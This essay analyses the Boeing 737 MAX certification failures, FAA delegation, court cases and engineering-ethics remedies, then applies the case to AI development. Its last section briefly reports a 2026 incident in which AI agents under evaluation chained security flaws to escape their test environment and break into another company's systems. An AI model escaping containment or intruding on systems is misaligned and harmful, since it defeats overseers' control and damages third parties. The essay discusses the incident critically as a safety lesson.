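Something similar happened with the 787. According to testimony reported by the Senate Commerce Committee, an FAA engineer warned that the plane's lithium-ion battery could cause an uncontrolled fire because it had no fireproof enclosure. The FAA required a steel box only after battery fires had grounded the fleet.

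The FAA was also short of staff. The Senate committee found too few safety engineers in the office that oversaw Boeing, and POGO's *Corrupted Oversight* recounts a government watchdog's 2015 warning that the FAA had no adequate way to tell whether teams like this one were large enough. But the shortage does not explain why managers took work from people who wanted to keep it. Nicole Potter, an FAA propulsion engineer, said supervisors repeatedly asked her to give up the right to approve safety documents. A former FAA engineer told Gates that managers thought the agency "had retained too much".

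Other evidence suggests capture but does not prove it. Ali Bahrami, who ran the FAA's Seattle office when the MAX program began, left in 2013 for a trade group that represents Boeing, urged Congress to support "maximum use of delegation", and returned in 2017 as the FAA's head of safety. He may simply have believed in delegation. In a February 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43 percent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much and 49 percent believed that safety concerns would go unaddressed. The survey measured opinions across the whole organization, not what happened on the MAX. The evidence as a whole supports capture as an explanation for why managers deferred to Boeing and gave it so much work, but it does not show that anyone at the FAA knowingly let a dangerous MCAS through.

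### Three official verdicts

Herkert and colleagues contrast two reports from early 2020. A special committee appointed by Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao found the certification process "appropriate and effective" and said that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. The House committee, in its preliminary findings, called the FAA's certification of the MAX "grossly insufficient". It used the same words about the agency's oversight in its final report that September.

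Neither body was neutral, since Chao's department includes the FAA and only the Democratic majority's staff wrote the House report. The special committee assessed the certification system in general and recommended strengthening it and adding staff, while the House investigators examined how it had worked for the MAX. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the aircraft complied with the rules. The House investigators took two crashes of a compliant aircraft in under five months as proof that the rules were flawed.

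The Joint Authorities Technical Review had already taken a position between these two views in October 2019. As AVweb's *Review Panel* summarizes it, the FAA delegated too much, knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently, and never evaluated it as one complete function. Yet the panel wanted to improve the certification system, not replace it. Its criticism deserves extra weight because the FAA took part in the review, and it fits the history of MCAS better than "appropriate and effective."

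### The 2020 law and the door plug

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, the December 2020 law that set the deadline for central alerting systems, also changed how the FAA oversees manufacturers. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command, a requirement that would have covered MCAS. The FAA must also approve each employee a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf.

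The article also notes that the FAA had stopped using Boeing staff to approve newly built MAX aircraft. According to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*, the agency took over those approvals in 2019 and did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. It returned the power for both models in September 2025 after reviewing Boeing's production quality. This power covered the final check of each finished aircraft, while Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS was part of the design approval, so withdrawing the power did not address the problems with that analysis.

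In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The NTSB found that the bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. The FAA was then issuing the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX itself, yet this one had left the factory without the bolts. The accident provides little evidence about the new design rules, but it shows that returning final approval of each aircraft to the FAA is not enough if inspectors cannot see how the work was done.

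The FAA responded by limiting production to 38 MAX aircraft a month, which directly restrained Boeing's income. *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (Yamat and Funk, 2025) reports that the agency raised the limit in October 2025. The new limit was 42, and by May 2026 the agency supported 47, according to Shepardson (2026). The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said then that "it's important for the country that Boeing is successful". The remark shows that the agency's leadership still considers Boeing's commercial success when it discusses production, though the remark alone is not evidence of capture.

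### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

The FAA certified the MAX 7, the smallest version, on August 3, 2026. The new law had made the process much longer, according to Digital Journal's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026). The FAA (2026) said it had "performed or directly reviewed significant work" on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. It had known too little about MCAS in these areas. It also required new flight-control software and a redesigned engine anti-ice system, because the old one could overheat and weaken the structure around the engine inlet.

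The FAA then certified the MAX 10, the largest version, on October 20. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, calls it the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law, although Congress had exempted it from the rule on central alerting systems. Its approval set the deadlines for the safety improvements that Congress required in return for the exemption. Newly certificated 737s must have them from October 2027, and existing MAX aircraft by October 2029.

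Boeing still writes the safety assessments. In July 2026, Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reported that they were 32 percent complete and that the final documents had yet to go to the FAA for review. The FAA issued the certificate about three months later. The percentage does not prove that anyone rushed, because it may count only assessments that Boeing had formally closed. It also does not show how much time FAA engineers had to review the finished versions.

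The FAA investigated a software fault in the 737 shortly before that approval. In August 2026 Boeing warned airlines about two versions of the software in the plane's flight management computer, which guides it along a programmed route. If a pilot changed the route after breaking off a landing, the autopilot could switch from its vertical navigation mode to a simpler way of controlling pitch. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* reported the FAA's inquiry on September 26. On October 2 a panel of the agency's safety experts decided that the fault was not a safety concern, because pilots keep full control and the cockpit indications are "clear and unambiguous".

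The decision removed one of the last obstacles to the MAX 10. Like the 2016 assessment of MCAS, it relied on pilots to notice a change and respond. This fault is much milder, since the software does not counteract the pilot's control of the aircraft. Boeing had also told airlines about it before any accident. Johnsson (2026), in *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn’t a safety hazard*, reports that Boeing would send airlines instructions for recognizing and handling the fault, and that the FAA would alert American airlines and foreign regulators.

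## Who was responsible, and what engineers should do differently

Thousands of people worked on the 737 MAX, and none of them set out to build an aircraft that one bad sensor could bring down. Philosophers call the difficulty of assigning blame in such cases the problem of many hands. Herkert and colleagues distinguish two versions. In the first, so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to tell who is to blame. In the second, each decision does little or no harm by itself, but together the decisions do serious damage. The people involved then deserve less blame than a single person who had made all the decisions.

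The choice between the versions matters, because a decision that was plainly bad by itself does not fit the second one. Herkert and colleagues work with the first. They accept that some people at Boeing may not have known the broader picture, but they hold that some decisions were "so clearly misguided" that a competent engineer should have seen the implications anyway. They also distrust the plea that too many people were involved for anyone to have known, which they call a common and often dubious excuse. (Their advice to teachers drifts back to the second version. It presents the case as one in which small, well-intended decisions combined into a tragedy.)

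They list four decisions for which responsibility may be hard to assign:

- repositioning the engines
- masking the resulting instability with MCAS
- relying on only one angle-of-attack sensor
- neither informing pilots about MCAS nor training them properly

They describe the first three as arguably "fundamental errors in engineering judgement".

### What engineers could have seen

The claim about competent engineers is hard to defend for the first two decisions. Flight tests after the crashes found that the MAX has acceptable stall characteristics without MCAS. If so, moving the engines and using software to correct the feel of the control column were not obvious mistakes.

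Herkert and colleagues report that in 2015 an unnamed Boeing engineer raised the issue of MCAS relying on one sensor in an email. The issue was real but not yet urgent, because MCAS was still the weak early version. It became urgent in the spring of 2016, when Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. That year, one of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA raised concerns about faulty sensor data. At least one engineer saw the danger, so a competent engineer could have seen it, but others who worked on the design may not have had the same facts.

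Leaving MCAS out of the manual fits the second version of the problem better. Omitting a weak system that almost never activates might seem harmless, and strengthening it looked to its designers like an improvement in handling. The FAA officials who agreed to the omission did not know that the system had been strengthened. Only someone who knew of both steps could see that pilots would be flying with a powerful system they had never heard of.

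The article cites two other warnings from inside Boeing. In 2016 Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot, told a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in a flight simulator. This shows that he had noticed erratic behavior, but not that he understood its cause or told anyone who could fix it. Curtis Ewbank, a senior engineer, filed an internal ethics complaint in 2019, after both crashes. He said managers had blocked a system that might have detected faulty angle-of-attack readings, probably the computed airspeed display they rejected in 2013. His complaint is evidence of how Boeing had weighed cost against safety years earlier.

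### What the codes require

Herkert and colleagues judge these decisions against engineering societies' codes of ethics. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics tells its members to "hold paramount" the public's safety, health and welfare. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) also requires its members to disclose dangers promptly. Engineers may consider cost and schedule, but safety comes first. Herkert and colleagues conclude that the design errors "would thus seem to be clear violations" of the codes.

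The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics* (1997), which the article also cites, is more useful than a general duty to put safety first. That duty is too broad to settle how many sensors a system needs, and Boeing's engineers could reply that they believed the design was safe. Under the code, engineers should approve software only if they have a "well-founded belief" in its safety. Boeing's belief depended on pilots reacting within seconds, and a professional test pilot had already taken more than 10 seconds. Anyone who knew that result and still relied on prompt reactions would have had trouble meeting this standard.

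The codes are also hard to enforce. Many are not legally binding, and an "industry exemption" frees most engineers in large American corporations from professional registration. These engineers can therefore work without a license that could be revoked for approving an unsafe design.

### Who was held to account

Boeing fired its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. Herkert and colleagues left the legal questions aside and expected court proceedings to explore the decision-making in detail, but the criminal courts have examined only a small part of what happened.

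Forkner was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges, according to Flying. The Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* announced that a grand jury had accused him of deceiving the FAA group that evaluated the aircraft. Prosecutors said he did so to spare Boeing the cost of more pilot training. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him on all four counts of wire fraud. AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case* reports that the jurors took less than two hours. His lawyers had argued that he did not know about critical changes to MCAS and that Boeing and the FAA had made him a scapegoat. One juror suggested the case was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", which is close to describing the problem of many hands.

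The verdict means prosecutors did not prove that Forkner intended to deceive the FAA. The jury was not asked whether the design was negligent or who should be held responsible for the single sensor.

The case against Boeing itself lasted much longer and never reached trial. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. The department filed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day, which suspends the charge while the company meets certain conditions. Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts charged and agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement.

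The Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records what followed. In October 2022 the court ruled that the conspiracy had directly harmed relatives of people killed in the crashes, which made them crime victims with a right to be consulted. In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement. The two sides proposed a plea deal that July, but the court rejected it in December. They signed a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025, and in June the court canceled the trial date.

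The judge dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025. Under the new agreement, Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures (Fortune, 2025). It could also choose its own compliance consultant.

In February 2026, 31 families asked a federal appeals court to revive the case (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Fifth Circuit refused on March 31 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). It held that the Justice Department had not violated the families' rights to consultation and fair treatment, and that the court had no jurisdiction to review whether the dismissal served the public interest. The department can still refile the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement. In May, the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

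All of these criminal proceedings concerned what Boeing told the FAA, not the decisions about the engines or the sensor, which Herkert, Borenstein and Miller consider the clearest errors of engineering judgment.

Boeing has accepted responsibility more fully in civil court. Finn (2026) reports in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash feels vindicated* that the company admitted 100 percent responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in a public courtroom in August 2026. In what appears to be the same case, a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. The admission and award establish that the company must pay for the deaths, but not which of its managers or engineers made the decisions that led to them.

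### Do the proposed remedies work?

Herkert and colleagues want companies to strengthen internal ethics processes and respond seriously to anonymous complaints. They think professional societies should do more to explain and enforce their codes of ethics and to support engineers who follow them. They also want universities to teach moral courage, perhaps by having students play the engineers, managers, regulators and passengers in the MAX case.

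Boeing had a compliance department before the crashes, so a channel for complaints is not enough. The employee who worried about faulty sensor data raised the concern inside the company, and another who insisted on stricter fire-suppression tests lost his place on the program.

After the crashes, Boeing's board had lead engineers report primarily to the chief engineer instead of to business managers. Chary (2024), in *Employee Grievance Redressal and Corporate Ethics*, quotes the journalist Peter Robison as saying that under the earlier arrangement, none of the 1,500 engineers on the MAX reported directly to its chief engineer. The change gives an engineer's objection a better chance of reaching someone who is not responsible for the budget, but it does not by itself show that managers now act differently.

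The Justice Department's 2024 finding is the closest thing to a test of a formal ethics program at Boeing. Under threat of prosecution, the company had promised to run a program to prevent and detect fraud. More than three years later, the department concluded that Boeing had failed to "design, implement, and enforce" one. The program concerned fraud, not engineering safety, so the finding is only indirect evidence about safety complaints. But it does show that a large company may not keep its promises even under a legal agreement.

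Chary also argues that complaints should be handled better, and cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016 which found that undue pressure on the FAA's representatives came partly from schedules and costs. Chary's study analyzes statements by seven people chosen for their relevance. It documents concerns that Boeing did not take seriously, but a sample like this can't show whether a better complaints system would have changed the outcome.

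There is even less evidence about teaching. Herkert and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Hess and Fore of 26 ethics interventions in engineering programs. Only seven (27 percent) aimed to develop "ethical courage, confidence or commitment", and that figure doesn't show whether those seven succeeded. Other studies they cite examine students' feelings about professional responsibility and their awareness of engineering's social side. None of this research follows graduates into a company to see whether they object to an unsafe design, or whether anyone listens.

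One of the article's precedents shows that engineers' courage is not always enough to prevent a disaster. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, warned his supervisors about the space shuttle's booster rockets six months before the *Challenger* accident in 1986. The night before the launch, he and other engineers argued against it because cold could affect the boosters' seals. NASA launched anyway, and seven astronauts died.

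### Two replies in the same journal

Elaine Englehardt, Patricia Werhane and Lisa Newton gave more weight to the organization in a 2021 article in *Science and Engineering Ethics*. They argued that some disasters result from complex organizational circumstances rather than deliberate misdeeds, though people often look for culprits afterward. They believed that "ethical blind spots" at Boeing contributed to the crashes.

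They agree with Herkert and colleagues that the company's culture damaged its engineering. They disagree mainly about how much a competent person can be expected to notice inside such a company. If the organization keeps people from seeing a hazard, telling them to be braver will not help much.

In *Repentance as Rebuke*, Dekker, Layson and Woods (2022) discuss the most experienced safety engineer in the FAA's Seattle office, who had no part in assessing MCAS before the first crash. After the second, he attended meetings about the repair uninvited, and in 2021 he publicly criticized the agency while still working there. Dekker and his colleagues interpret his remorse as moral injury, the lasting harm that people suffer when they violate their own moral beliefs, fail to prevent such a violation, or feel betrayed by those in authority.

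Dekker and colleagues first disagree with the article about hindsight. People who know the outcome tend to attribute it to one person's failure to act and overlook other factors that might have defeated any attempt to intervene. Engineers also work with more uncertainty than finished documents show, and a long record of success can hide new dangers. Dekker and colleagues think the remedy is testing that can reveal problems nobody thought to look for. Boeing's simulator trials could not do this because they reproduced the stabilizer's movement but not the false alerts.

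Hindsight does not excuse MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. Boeing's own tanker already had a version of MCAS with at least two, and people inside the company raised the problem before the crashes. The objection about hindsight still has some force, because a program the size of the MAX produces an enormous number of emails, and investigators naturally notice the ones that proved right.

Dekker and colleagues also reject the usual advice that engineers should speak up. They draw on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who found that NASA engineers in the 1980s had adopted their employer's goals. Such engineers take pride in solving the problem within its limits, so they do not see themselves as silently resisting management. Dekker and colleagues argue that engineering has already failed if engineers need special protection or heroism to question a design, because questioning designs is their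 job.

This objection counts more against making moral courage the main remedy than against teaching it at all. A company can improve its tests and reporting lines and still need someone to report an unwelcome result. The FAA engineer's story, however, suggests that he lacked access rather than courage, because his managers had kept him away from the system he was qualified to question.

Dekker and colleagues prefer to change what companies reward. They cite research linking chief executives' stock options to more product safety problems. From 2014, Boeing tied a significant part of its top executives' long-term pay to shareholder returns. Dekker and colleagues also cite a study suggesting that less attention to the stock price might have left more money for testing the MAX, though they acknowledge that the study could not prove this.

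### Applying the case to AI

Two papers use the MAX as a warning about artificial intelligence. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) compare the MAX with *Challenger* and the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and argue that companies building AI systems face similar pressures. Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how an organization comes to accept a dangerous practice because nothing has yet gone wrong.

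The comparison is most convincing on commercial pressure and on trust in place of independent checks. Leading AI companies are racing each other, as Boeing was racing Airbus. Barkett and colleagues write that trust between Boeing and the FAA had replaced verification. AI companies also define and run many of the safety evaluations meant to constrain their own releases, and outsiders often lack the expertise to check them. The paper recommends outside evaluators who do not depend on the developer for access or money. Inside the companies, it recommends that managers answer safety objections in writing, and that there be a way to escalate objections that bypasses the managers responsible for the release. This is a more specific version of the complaint channels Herkert and colleagues want, but it is equally untested.

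The MAX is not a very good example of normalized deviance. NASA had seen damaged seals on flight after flight, but the MAX had been in service for only 17 months when the first one crashed, and Boeing had no comparable series of MCAS failures to get used to. Barkett and colleagues also write that Boeing's engineers "knew the risks", which is too broad, since many of them had concluded that the risk was low. Barkett and colleagues are more careful about AI. They concede that their evidence is consistent with companies learning from experience as well as with drift toward failure. To tell the two apart, they propose checking whether companies revise their safety policies after new safety findings or after moves by competitors.

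Tallam (2025), in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI*, presents MCAS as a case of misaligned AI and attributes "goal misgeneralization" to it, a term for a system that misapplies a learned objective in new situations. But MCAS had no learned objective. It followed fixed rules that Boeing's engineers had written, as Tallam acknowledges by calling it a "static rule-based system".

The paper also faults MCAS for not learning from feedback, but Boeing repaired it without making it learn. Boeing added a comparison between two sensors and stricter limits on what the software could do, which are fixed rules like those in the original software. Engineers could have predicted the original failure by working out what the original rules would do with a false sensor reading.

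They usually cannot do this with a modern AI model, because most of its behavior comes from training, not from rules that someone wrote down. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation combined several security flaws to escape their test environment, then broke into another company's systems. MCAS could never have bypassed its limits, and a second sensor and a few stricter rules made it much safer. There is no equally simple repair for a system whose designers cannot list in advance what it might do.
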